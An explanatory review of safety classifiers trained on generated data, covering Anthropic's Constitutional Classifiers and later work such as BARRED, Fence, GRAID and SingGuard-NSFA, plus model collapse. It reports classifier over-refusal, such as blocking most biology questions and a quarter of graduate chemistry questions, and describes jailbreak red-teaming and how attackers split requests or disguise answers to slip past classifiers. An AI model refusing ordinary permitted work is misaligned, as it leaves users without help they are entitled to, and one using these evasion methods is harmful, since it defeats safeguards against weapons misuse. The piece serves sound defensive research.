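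This test favours the classifiers in two ways. First, Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives, so the thresholds were partly fitted to such attacks. The benefit is probably small because there were only two thresholds to set. Second, and more importantly, an automated process composed the attacks, whereas a human attacker can study the system's responses and adapt.

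In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration of a later version of the system, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, which nobody had found in the prototype's test. Unlike real attackers, participants had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough.

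Sharma and colleagues also applied their improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, which helps separate the effect of the method from that of the rules' subject. They measured a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic. When they replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, but the red-teamers had not designed those prompts to defeat the new version.

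### Which generated examples helped

The later system also had more training data, more kinds of augmentation and a better list of permitted topics, so its lower refusal rate has several possible causes. Sharma and colleagues varied some of these separately and compared the share of jailbreaks that the classifiers caught when the false-positive rate stayed within the same limits.

| What they changed | What they kept fixed | Effect on jailbreak detection |
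|---|---|---|
| Size of the classifier, across five models | Amount of data and training settings | Consistent improvement |
| Amount of training data | The base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Substantial improvement |
| Number of augmentations | Training data at a quarter of the full amount | General improvement |
| Inclusion of generated permitted examples | The fixed pool of harmless examples | Improvement of over 40% |

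Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. The output classifiers did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Only the techniques used in the requests were held out, so the answers were not necessarily of a new kind, and some of these techniques made the chatbot write clumsy answers that were easier to recognise as suspicious.

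Adding more generated data had made OpenAI's moderation classifier worse, but OpenAI already had plenty of well-labelled real examples. Anthropic started without a comparable set of real harmful examples, and it also filtered the generator's output.

Training a classifier on more permitted examples can help it catch forbidden ones, because it allows the developer to set a lower threshold for blocking. Suppose a classifier was trained on little ordinary chemistry and gives some harmless chemistry questions scores as high as 0.7. The developer has to set the threshold above 0.7 to avoid blocking them, so a disguised harmful request with a score of 0.6 gets through. If training on permitted chemistry brings the harmless scores below 0.3, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.3, which blocks the harmful request even though its score is still 0.6.

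Sharma and colleagues also removed one group of permitted examples at a time: harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects outside chemistry. Each removal clearly reduced performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. The classifiers evidently learned something from the generated examples that they did not learn from the contractors' general pool. The experiment does not show whether generated text was better than human writing on the same topics, because the team did not commission a matching set from people.

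### When permitted examples come too close to the line

The team also generated training data through automated red teaming. They gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks, including long conversations. To balance these, a model also wrote harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as "What is sarin gas?" and "Are chemical weapons banned under international law?" Together, the attacks and questions usually made up less than 2% of the training samples.

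These questions are hard negatives. The team found that data from automated red teaming improved the prototype. In preliminary experiments for the later system, however, the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier, so the team left out all the data from automated red teaming.

A hard negative is useful only if its label is right. "What is sarin gas?" is a permitted general question, but a conversation that begins there may move gradually towards production. The generator has to keep the conversation within what the policy permits, and the classifier's developers may not have specified that limit exactly. Examples closer to the limit could be more useful for training, but they are also more likely to be mislabelled.

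Low-quality harmful examples caused a similar problem. Some generated attacks got replies from the target model that had little to do with the original harmful question, and classifiers trained on these examples blocked too many harmless requests. The team therefore compared each reply with a helpful-only model's direct answer to the question, and kept the attack only if the two shared enough information.

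Classifiers did better when training started from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku than from the finished chatbot, probably because the chatbot's safety training conflicted with the classifiers' narrower rules. For instance, a chatbot may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, but this classifier should block only content about chemical weapons.

### Specialist questions and real conversations

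The later system wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Research chemists might therefore have found the classifiers unusable, even though students with elementary questions would hardly have noticed them.

Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. Their evidence is that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, although they compared the sizes with robustness fixed at only 20%. The generated data may also have contributed. Most of the permitted chemistry topics concerned everyday products, school lessons and general descriptions of industrial processes. If advanced, technical language appeared mostly in the harmful examples, the classifiers could have learned to treat it as a warning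 sign. Adding graduate-level topics to the permitted list and retraining a classifier of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

Real users' chemistry questions fell between these extremes. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The latter figure is about nine times the overall increase of 0.38 percentage points, which is an average over traffic that includes few chemistry questions.

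The overall increase of 0.38 percentage points is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues measured it on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, so it corresponds to 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

Generated examples were also unsuitable for setting the thresholds, because the false-positive rate on them depended partly on how many examples the team chose to generate on each topic. To estimate how often users would be wrongly refused, the team needed requests in roughly their natural proportions, so it set limits using WildChat and OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse. Classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations. On single WildChat requests, the total false-positive rate could be at most 5%, and on OR-Bench the increase could be at most 5 percentage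 points.

Real conversations thus determined where the system drew the line, even though the harmful training examples were synthetic.

### Rebuilding the 23.7% cost

The later system increased the cost of answering a request by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from the prices Anthropic charged outside developers and the average lengths of 1,000 real exchanges. Inputs averaged 19,323 tokens, because they could include documents and earlier turns, while answers averaged 607.

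Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists the guarded model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *Claude 3.5 Haiku* lists the classifiers' base model at $0.80 and $4. The input classifier read the whole input and generated one token as its verdict. The output classifier read the answer and produced a score without generating any tokens.

| Component | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of 1,000 exchanges |
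|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded chatbot | 19,323 | 607 | $67.08 |
| Input classifier | 19,323 | 1 | $15.46 |
| Output classifier | 607 | 0 | $0.49 |

The two classifiers together cost $15.95, and 15.95 / 67.08 is 23.8%, almost exactly the published figure. Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*, noted that Haiku had previously cost $1 and $5. At those prices the overhead would have been 29.7%, so the team evidently used the lower prices, which helps to date the calculation.

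The input classifier accounted for 97% of the added cost, because it had to read every long document that users supplied. For a service whose requests and answers were each 500 tokens long, the same classifiers would add about 9%. If the classifiers had been as expensive as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prototype's base model, they would have added about 89% to the cost of the average exchange.

These figures cover only the computation used to run the classifiers, estimated from list prices. They exclude generating the data and training the classifiers, which a developer does once for each version.

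### Constitutional Classifiers++

By January 2026 Anthropic had redesigned the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the chatbot to reassemble, or have the chatbot disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. Both kinds of attack tend to make the chatbot less capable, but the loss varies widely, so an attacker might find a version that leaves the chatbot almost as capable as before.

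The first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It needed no special training because the team simply let an ordinary input classifier continue reading as the chatbot answered. In red teaming, the number of successful attacks per attempt fell by about half. Because the training recipe stayed the same, this improvement came from the architecture rather than better synthetic data.

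The second change was to use two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. It is acceptable for the first stage to raise many false alarms because the second can clear them.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which needs little extra computation because it reuses activations that the chatbot already produces while writing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a typical open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe passes roughly 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final decision combines the two scores. This works well partly because the probe's mistakes differ from the classifier's more than two separate classifiers' mistakes differ from each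 other.

The team tested four versions against red-teamers. It counted an attack as high-risk if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Relative running cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
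| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of successful attacks, but that rate is based on only one success in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four, so some of the difference could be luck. The versions also guarded different chatbots, and for the last two versions Anthropic changed some of the questions and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. Rewards do not attract every capable attacker. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

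### A loss that ignores harmless openings

The probe uses a new loss that deals with the innocent opening of a harmful answer. It first averages the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one strange token cannot trigger an alarm. It then weights each position by the averaged score z_t:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ), with the sum over all positions j

A positive z_t means the probe gives the text a more than 50% probability of being harmful. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how heavily the loss weights the highest scores.

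An answer that is harmful only at the end might have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3. The third position has a weight of 0.998, so the two low scores hardly count. The weighted loss is 0.06, whereas adding the three losses would give 8.1. If the answer were harmless, the same scores would give a weighted loss of 3.0, because nearly all the weight would fall on the false alarm at the third position. In the team's tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the success rate of attacks, and using both reduced it most.

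### What changed in the training data

Cunningham and colleagues kept the 2025 synthetic pipeline for most of their systems, with rules covering the same broad set of weapons as the prototype's. For the probe, they replaced each example's yes-or-no label with a probability from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4. The original labels worked about as well, so this change explains little of the improvement.

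The researchers trained the probe on only about a quarter of the available exchanges because more data did not help. This differs from the 2025 result that larger datasets improved detection, but a linear probe has far fewer parameters to train than a whole language model.

The training data may also have included some human attacks. The team evaluated the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was never used for training, which implies that other red-teamers' work was. If so, the newer classifiers learned from both human and generated attacks, and the paper has no experiment that separates the two contributions.

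### About 1% more computation and 0.05% refusals

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system has a compute overhead of about 1% and a refusal rate of 0.05%. The 2025 figures were much higher, at 23.7% and 0.38%, but they are not exactly comparable with the new ones.

The 1% is a share of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, which is more expensive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the chatbot used in the earlier calculation. The 2025 classifiers would have added only about 4.8% to the cost of a model five times as expensive as Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of relative costs is therefore more informative. It shows a saving of more than 96%, which came from the probe, the two-stage design, newer models and more efficient software.

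Anthropic calculates that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure came from a small sample and a system with different rules. In the 2026 study, the team's reconstruction of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall within that study was about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the final system would have blocked during a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, when it scored conversations without acting on them. Anthropic calls these queries harmless, but the measurement counts every flagged query, including any that were harmful.

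The 2026 results also show that false-positive rates can differ between a public collection of real conversations and a company's own traffic. The team set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, a difference of almost a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data that better represent this traffic, and generating examples that teach the exact boundary between permitted and forbidden requests.

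### Testing the contribution of synthetic data

Adding classifiers to the chatbot cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. This shows that the whole system worked, but not whether model-generated training data was better or worse than real harmful examples would have been. Neither study trained a matched classifier on real harmful data and compared it with the one trained on model-generated data at the same false-positive rate.

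In the 2025 study's closest comparison, Sharma and colleagues tested their trained Haiku classifiers against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a description of the task but no special training. In one setup, Sonnet also received 32 examples from the synthetic dataset, and in another it could reason before answering. The Haiku classifiers caught more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on a large generated dataset helps, since a smaller model did better than a larger one given only instructions or a few examples.

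Anthropic's reward programmes have produced thousands of human-written attacks, so a direct comparison with model-written examples now seems feasible. Red-teamers differ somewhat from real attackers, because they know they are taking part in a test and work on set questions for money. But their attacks would at least show whether a classifier trained only on model-written harmful examples misses something.

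The clearest practical advantage of generated data is that developers can replace it quickly when the rules change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, almost all biology questions were blocked, and flagged requests went to Claude Opus 5, which had less biological expertise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the constitution to detail which harmless uses were permitted, with advice from internal and external experts. Within several weeks, it developed new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to Opus 5.

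Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but does not say how often either version missed them. Part of the 85% may come from a more permissive policy rather than more accurate classification. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a 60% fall in cybersecurity false positives with Claude Fable 5.1 and attributed some of it to a similar policy change, which let users search for software vulnerabilities.

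## Safety classifiers trained from a written policy

Anthropic generated training data with a model it had trained not to refuse, then invited hundreds of people to attack the resulting classifiers. Most companies that build a product on a chatbot cannot do either. They may also have rules that no public dataset covers, such as a ban on revealing where individual employees are. A large model can check every message against such a rule, but this is slow, expensive and inconsistent on borderline cases.

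*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a large model only to write and check the training data for a smaller classifier. The method starts from a written policy and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. It has to overcome two common faults of generated data: the examples are too similar to each other, and some have the wrong label.

### How BARRED generates an example

GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, does all the writing and judging:

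1. It lists the dimensions of the policy, meaning the ways in which cases can differ that affect the right label. For the privacy rule, one such difference is whether a location belongs to an employee or to a public building.
2. It lists many variations on each dimension and estimates how probable each one is. Asking for a whole range avoids a problem with single requests, which mostly produce typical cases.
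3. A program picks a dimension, a variation and a target label at random.
4. GPT-5-mini writes an example that fits all three and lies close to the line between permitted and forbidden. It also explains why the label is right.
5. Three copies of GPT-5-mini debate the label. An advocate always defends it, while two judges can change their verdicts. If both judges agree with the label after the first or second round, the example joins the training set.
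6. If they don't, GPT-5-mini revises the example in response to their objections and the debate starts again. After a fixed number of failures, the program discards the example.

The process ends when it has 1,000 accepted examples. The random choices make unusual variations as frequent as common ones, and make about half the examples violations. This helps a classifier learn the boundary between violations and non-violations, but the dataset does not reflect how often each kind of case occurs in real use.

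### One example from draft to acceptance

Mazza and Levi trace an example for a customer-service rule about repeated messages. In it, a customer asks about a parlay, a combined bet that pays out only if every part wins.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | The chatbot must give a set reply if a user sends or rewords the same message three times |
| Target label | The user has not repeated a message often enough |
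| Variation | Messages that differ by a word that reverses their meaning, and so should not count as repeats |
| Draft | The user asks whether adding bets raises the payout, whether adding bets lowers it, and whether removing bets lowers it |
| First round | One judge accepts the label and the other rejects it |
| Second round | Each judge switches to the other's verdict, so they still disagree |
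| Objection | All three questions ask how the number of bets affects the payout, so they could be one message reworded |
| Revision | The second question disappears, and the user ends by asking about cashing out early |

The revised conversation has only two questions about the number of bets, so the rule does not apply whether or not they count as repeats. Mazza and Levi present this as a successful revision, and the label is safer. But the new example avoids the point on which the judges disagreed, which is whether a reversed question counts as a repeat, so a classifier trained on it will not learn the answer. The company that wrote the rule would probably want to know about the disagreement, because it shows that the rule is unclear.

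Other revisions corrected plain mistakes. In one privacy example, the target label required a conversation that revealed no employee's location, but the draft gave the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected it in both rounds, and the revision gave the coordinates of service centres instead.

Sometimes the debate produced agreement. One draft with the target label "no health advice" explained adjuvants, the ingredients that strengthen the body's response to a vaccine. One judge at first counted any such information as advice. It changed its verdict when given the argument that the text recommended nothing, and the example passed.

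A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that 20% of drafts have the wrong label, and that each judge accepts 90% of the right labels and 10% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.3% of the accepted examples will have a wrong label. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 2.7%, the same as with one judge. BARRED's judges have different instructions, one to catch every possible case and the other to be strict, but they are the same model, so their mistakes are probably not independent.

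### BARRED's tests and results

Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks. The first two used rules about repetition and privacy from DynaGuard, a benchmark of conversations with custom policies. DynaGuard had only 34 test cases for repetition and 22 for privacy, so the team added human-labelled cases to reach 158 and 112. The third task was to check whether an AI agent's research plan followed its instructions. It used 82 good plans and 82 bad ones, which a person made by inserting faults into the good ones. The fourth used 200 texts from HealthE, a public dataset for detecting health advice.

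The table gives accuracy on these human-labelled tests. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is an OpenAI model that judges content against any policy supplied to it.

| Classifier | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano without training | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano trained with BARRED | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B trained with BARRED | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
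| GPT-5-mini, the generator | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |

Training on 1,000 generated examples raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by 9 to 44 percentage points, a large gain. Mazza and Levi also claim that their classifiers consistently outperform the alternatives, but the evidence for that is weaker. On three of the four tasks, the best trained classifier beat GPT-5-mini, the generator, by at most two points, or about three conversations out of 158. Matching the generator is still useful because a small model is faster and cheaper to run.

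On health advice, the trained classifier scored 16 points higher than GPT-5-mini, even though GPT-5-mini had written and checked all of the classifier's training data. The debate may have produced better labels than GPT-5-mini gives in a single answer.

The study does not include a classifier trained on real labelled data. One would have been easy to build for health advice, because HealthE has 5,656 labelled texts and the experiment used only 220 of them.

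To test the debate, Mazza and Levi trained a classifier on unchecked first drafts for one task, which they do not name. Accuracy on the human-labelled test fell from 85% to 58%. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples, accuracy was even lower, at 53%. They suggest that a model working alone tends to confirm its first judgement. Checking clearly matters, but the full debate may not be necessary. It combines a second opinion, an advocate, revision and the rejection of bad examples, and a vote between two judges might have done as well.

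Accuracy rose quickly with the first few variations the generator could draw on and more slowly with further ones, which supports planning for variety in advance.

### Matching the style of real text

BARRED's judges check labels, but no step tests whether a conversation resembles one a real customer would have. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) addresses this problem for two applications at JPMorgan Chase. The bank had logs of harmless questions but few violations, so a generator wrote the violations.

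A second model, the discriminator, then received one real and one generated question. It had to say which was which and explain how it could tell. A third model used the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, so that the next questions would be harder to distinguish from real ones. This design is inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, but here only the prompt changes.

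Lakara and colleagues kept the discriminator's prompt fixed because, when they allowed it to change too, it soon became an instruction to look for harmful content instead of unnatural writing. Every real question was harmless and every generated one was a violation, so the discriminator could then tell them apart without giving any useful advice about style.

The finished training data had the same weakness. Only the violations were generated, so a classifier could score well on the data by learning to recognise generated text. The test sets contained only real questions with human labels, so this shortcut would not help there.

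The results use the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, here permitted and forbidden questions.

Gemma-3-1B detected prompt injections with a macro F1 of 0.92 when trained on Fence's data, compared with 0.86 when trained on data from a single pass through the generator. GPT-5.2 with a written prompt scored 0.73. For detecting off-topic questions, the repeated rewriting raised macro F1 from 0.45 to 0.66, but the classifier's accuracy was 76%, and calling all 200 test questions on-topic would have scored 77%. Fence also has no step to check that generated questions break the rule.

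Cheng, Gentile and colleagues at IBM (2025) faced a different mismatch in *Backprompting*. They needed to detect health advice in a chatbot's answers, but public datasets mostly contain text that people wrote or selected. They gave each text to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, and asked what question the text might answer. They then asked the model that question and kept its reply. Instruction backtranslation, by contrast, keeps the human text as the answer.

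A reply does not always have the same label as the text it was generated from. Only 54% of the replies generated from HealthE's health advice were still advice, and for a second dataset the share was 18%. Cheng and colleagues therefore grouped similar replies into clusters (20 by default). A person labelled the most central reply in each cluster, and the others received the same label. When the team checked two replies from every cluster, 90% of the labels were right for HealthE and 87.5% for the second dataset. Most of the mistakes were medical information labelled as advice. Labelling one reply per cluster saves a great deal of work, but a single mistake by the labeller can mislabel more than a hundred examples.

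### Variety from geometry and from many generators

GRAID, from the bank Capital One, starts with labelled examples and tries to cover the same range of meanings with new ones. Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, represent each example as a vector t, the sum of the vectors for its tokens. They trained a Llama model to take this vector and a category of harm, and to write a matching text. The sum does not record the order of the words, so the model usually writes something similar to the original rather than a copy. The training loss is:

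L = CE + α · Σ w_i · ‖t − e_i‖, where w_i = exp(−‖t − e_i‖) / Σ exp(−‖t − e_j‖)

CE is the cross-entropy loss for predicting the text, and e_i is the vector for token i of the output. The weights w_i are largest for the tokens closest to t, so the extra term mainly draws those tokens towards the target. The team set α to 3. Averaging all the tokens instead had encouraged the model to write very short texts.

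In a second stage, another model rewrites the examples in different styles. A program rejects any rewrite that is too similar to its source. A language model then checks that the rewrite keeps the same category and follows the instructions. If a rewrite fails, it goes back with an explanation.

Rad and colleagues started with 600 examples per category from each of two public datasets of harmful content, BeaverTails and WildGuard. The first stage, which was geometric, added 600 examples per category, and the second, which used rewriting, added 1,200. In one combination of dataset and classifier, macro F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.67 after the first stage and 0.68 after the second. When the second stage used the same number of unchecked rewrites instead, macro F1 fell to 0.63. Unchecked rewrites had no effect or helped a little in the other three combinations, but checked rewrites did better in all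 four.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, covers 185 kinds of threat to AI agents, such as hidden instructions and password theft. For each kind, 74 open models wrote pairs of requests. Each pair has a dangerous request and a similarly worded harmless one, which serves as a hard negative. An invented example is "Send the password file to this address" and "Who should have permission to read the password file?"

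One model labelled each request, and the program discarded any request whose label differed from the intended one. After machine translation extended the set to 133 languages, a larger model labelled everything again. The final training set had 935,405 requests to agents and 274,034 responses from them. No person checked the labels, and both labelling models came from the Qwen family, so they may make the same mistakes. The study does not isolate the benefit of using 74 generators or of writing requests in pairs.

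### Generated and authentic examples compared

The best test of generated training data is to train one classifier on it and another on the same amount of real data, then evaluate both on new real cases. *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025) did this for cyberbullying detection. The table shows how the other studies compare.

| Study | What models wrote | Who checked the training labels | Test data | Result against training on real data |
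|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazza and Levi | All examples | Two model judges | Human-labelled cases, some with planted faults, and generated cases | No comparison |
| Lakara and colleagues | All violations | Nobody | Real questions | No comparison |
| Rad and colleagues | Three-quarters of the examples | A model | Public benchmarks | Macro F1 higher by 0.09–0.12, but with four times as many examples |
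| Cheng and colleagues | Replies to reconstructed questions | A person, for one reply per cluster | A labelled benchmark and real traffic | 82.1% accuracy, against 81.3% |
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | All examples | Two models | Generated requests and translated public benchmarks | No comparison |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Whole conversations | Nobody, and a model assigned them | Role-played student chats | 73.7% accuracy at best with equal amounts of data, against 80.9% |

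The authentic data in the cyberbullying study were WhatsApp chats in which groups of about ten students had played bullies, victims and their supporters. Linguists had labelled the 2,192 messages. The researchers gave Llama 3, GPT-4 and Grok 2 the same starting situations and roles, had them write whole conversations, and used a language model to label the messages. They then trained a small classifier ten times on each source and tested it on 439 authentic messages.

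| | Authentic | Llama | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 7.0 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Distinct words, as a share of each 1,000 tokens | 32% | 24% | 30% | 22% |
| Messages labelled harmful | 30% | 17% | 7% | 65% |
| Accuracy when trained on this source alone | 80.9% | 73.7% | 69.7% | 48.2% |
| Accuracy with half authentic and half generated data | – | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
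| Accuracy with all the authentic data and 40% extra generated data | – | 81.4% | 82.2% | 81.7% |

The generated messages were longer and less varied than the students' messages, and the share of harmful ones was far too low or far too high. These differences exist before any model collapse over several generations of training. The prompt asked for profanity, but GPT used hardly any, probably because of its safety training. Rad and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3 was poor at writing malicious text, and used a Mixtral model for GRAID's rewrites.

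About 70% of the test messages were harmless, so a classifier that always answered "harmless" would score 69.7%. Classifiers trained on GPT's data also averaged 69.7%, which made that data practically useless. Training on Llama's data closed about a third of the gap between this baseline and the accuracy achieved with authentic data. With 1.8 times as much text, Llama's data raised accuracy to 75.5%, about the same as a fifth of the authentic data did, so roughly 350 authentic messages were as useful as 3,150 generated ones. Some of the shortfall might disappear if the generated data had the right share of harmful messages, which the study did not try.

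Training on half of the authentic messages alone gave 80.4% accuracy, slightly more than the 79.8% with generated messages added. Kazemi and colleagues conclude from the mixtures that generated messages can replace half of the authentic ones with little loss, but this baseline suggests that the generated half contributed nothing. Generated messages did help when authentic ones were scarcer, raising accuracy from 75.3% to between 76.2% and 77.6% when only a fifth of the authentic messages were used.

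Adding GPT's messages to the full authentic set produced the highest-scoring trained classifier, at 82.2%. The gain of 1.3 points amounts to about six test messages and is smaller than the variation between training runs. GPT scored higher than this classifier, at 83.1%, when it classified the messages directly under the linguists' guidelines.

Backprompting did better in its comparison. Generated and public data worked about equally well, since the difference between 82.1% and 81.3% is only three of the 402 test texts. Its generator wrote in the style of the text the classifier would have to judge, whereas the cyberbullying generators had to imitate children. Simply mixing the two sources gave 80.6%, slightly worse than either alone. Training in two stages reached 85.3%, with the first stage using the public data and generated text about unrelated subjects, and the second using only replies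 that came from health advice.

The ranking changed when Cheng and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,000 samples of real traffic, only eight of which were health advice. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracies and false-positive rates.

| Training data | False alarms among 4,992 permitted texts | Health advice missed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | About 194 | About 1 |
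| Generated data only | 123 | 0 |
| First stage only | 35 | 3 |
| Both stages | 143 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues consider the first-stage classifier the best on real traffic because it had by far the fewest false alarms. But it missed three of the eight cases it was meant to find. Eight cases are too few to estimate recall, so the stronger result is that training on generated data alone led to about a third fewer false alarms than training on public data.

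### When training and test data share a generator

Several of these studies also report scores on generated tests, and those scores are usually higher. Suppose that violations of a rule take ten equally common forms, but a generator produces only six. A classifier that catches only those six will have 100% recall on a test from the same generator and 60% in real use. Checking the test's labels won't reveal the problem, because they are all correct. Scores can also be inflated when the training and test data share phrases the generator overuses, or its interpretation of an unclear rule.

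BARRED's results show signs of this. Mazza and Levi generated a second test set for each task with new seeds and variations, and a person verified its labels. On research plans, GPT-4.1, which had not trained on such data, was 80% accurate when a person had inserted the faults but only 58% accurate on the generated test. The trained GPT-4.1-nano was 93% accurate on the human-made faults and 98% accurate on the generated test, so its lead grew from 13 points to 40. Part of that lead may be real skill with borderline cases, but part may be familiarity with the faults that GPT-5-mini tends to invent.

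On health advice, GPT-5-mini itself scored 94% on the generated test and 73% on HealthE's texts. The generated test seems to match GPT-5-mini's idea of health advice more closely than the HealthE annotators'. However, the trained GPT-4.1-nano did slightly worse on the generated conversations about repeated messages than on the human-labelled ones.

To limit overlap with its training data, SingGuard-NSFA used different prompts for its generated test, removed near-duplicates of training examples and had seven models vote on each label. These steps keep training examples out of the test, but they cannot remove a shared style, and two of the seven models had also labelled the training data. SingGuard-NSFA therefore added a second test built from five public benchmarks of attacks on agents. The table compares its largest model with AgentDoG1.5, the competing model with the highest F1 score on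 both tests. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and class sizes.

| | Generated test | Test from public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are dangerous | 46% | 67% |
| F1 from flagging every request | 63% | 81% |
| SingGuard-NSFA: F1 | 97.0% | 91.3% |
| AgentDoG1.5: F1 | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| SingGuard-NSFA: false-positive rate | 4% | 33% |
| AgentDoG1.5: false-positive rate | 20% | 73% |

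SingGuard-NSFA's lead in F1 shrinks from 12.2 points to 6.6 on the public benchmarks. *SingGuard-NSFA* attributes this to the change in data source. But F1 scores from the two tests are hard to compare, because dangerous requests are more common in the public benchmarks, so even a classifier that flags everything gets a high score there.

SingGuard-NSFA caught about 98% of dangerous requests in both tests, but wrongly flagged 4% of harmless requests in the generated test and 33% in the second test. It had trained on harmless requests made by a process very similar to the one behind the generated test, which could explain some of this increase. That cannot explain all of it, because AgentDoG1.5 had no such advantage and its false-positive rate also rose steeply. The harmless requests in the second test came from benchmarks about attacks, so they may be unusually similar to dangerous ones,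 and models rather than people labelled them harmless.

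## Repeated training on generated data and the loss of rare cases

If a generator produces only six of ten common forms of violation, the dataset lacks the other four. That gap may become permanent if a model trained on the dataset generates the next one. Researchers call this kind of decline over successive generations model collapse, and it often begins with the rarest cases.

### Nine generations of a small language model

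*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each 64-token block of the original text, the model generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued for nine generations. They repeated the process five times.

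Fine-tuning on real text lowered the model's perplexity, also measured on real text, from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. Later models trained only on generated text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher, so they were clearly worse than the first fine-tuned model but still much better than one with no fine-tuning.

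In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the decline was minor. But these models made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

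Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made it less varied because beam search keeps only the most probable continuations. In similar experiments with GPT-2, *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) found that the text lost less variety when the model could draw any token according to its probability, but it was also less coherent.

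### Sampling, model and optimisation error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error, which can build up over the generations:

- **Sampling error** arises because every dataset is finite, so a rare case may be missing by chance. It disappears as the number of samples grows towards infinity.
- **Model error** arises when the model cannot represent the real pattern. A single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters, for example, gives a high probability to the empty space between them.
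- **Optimisation error** arises when training does not find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data.

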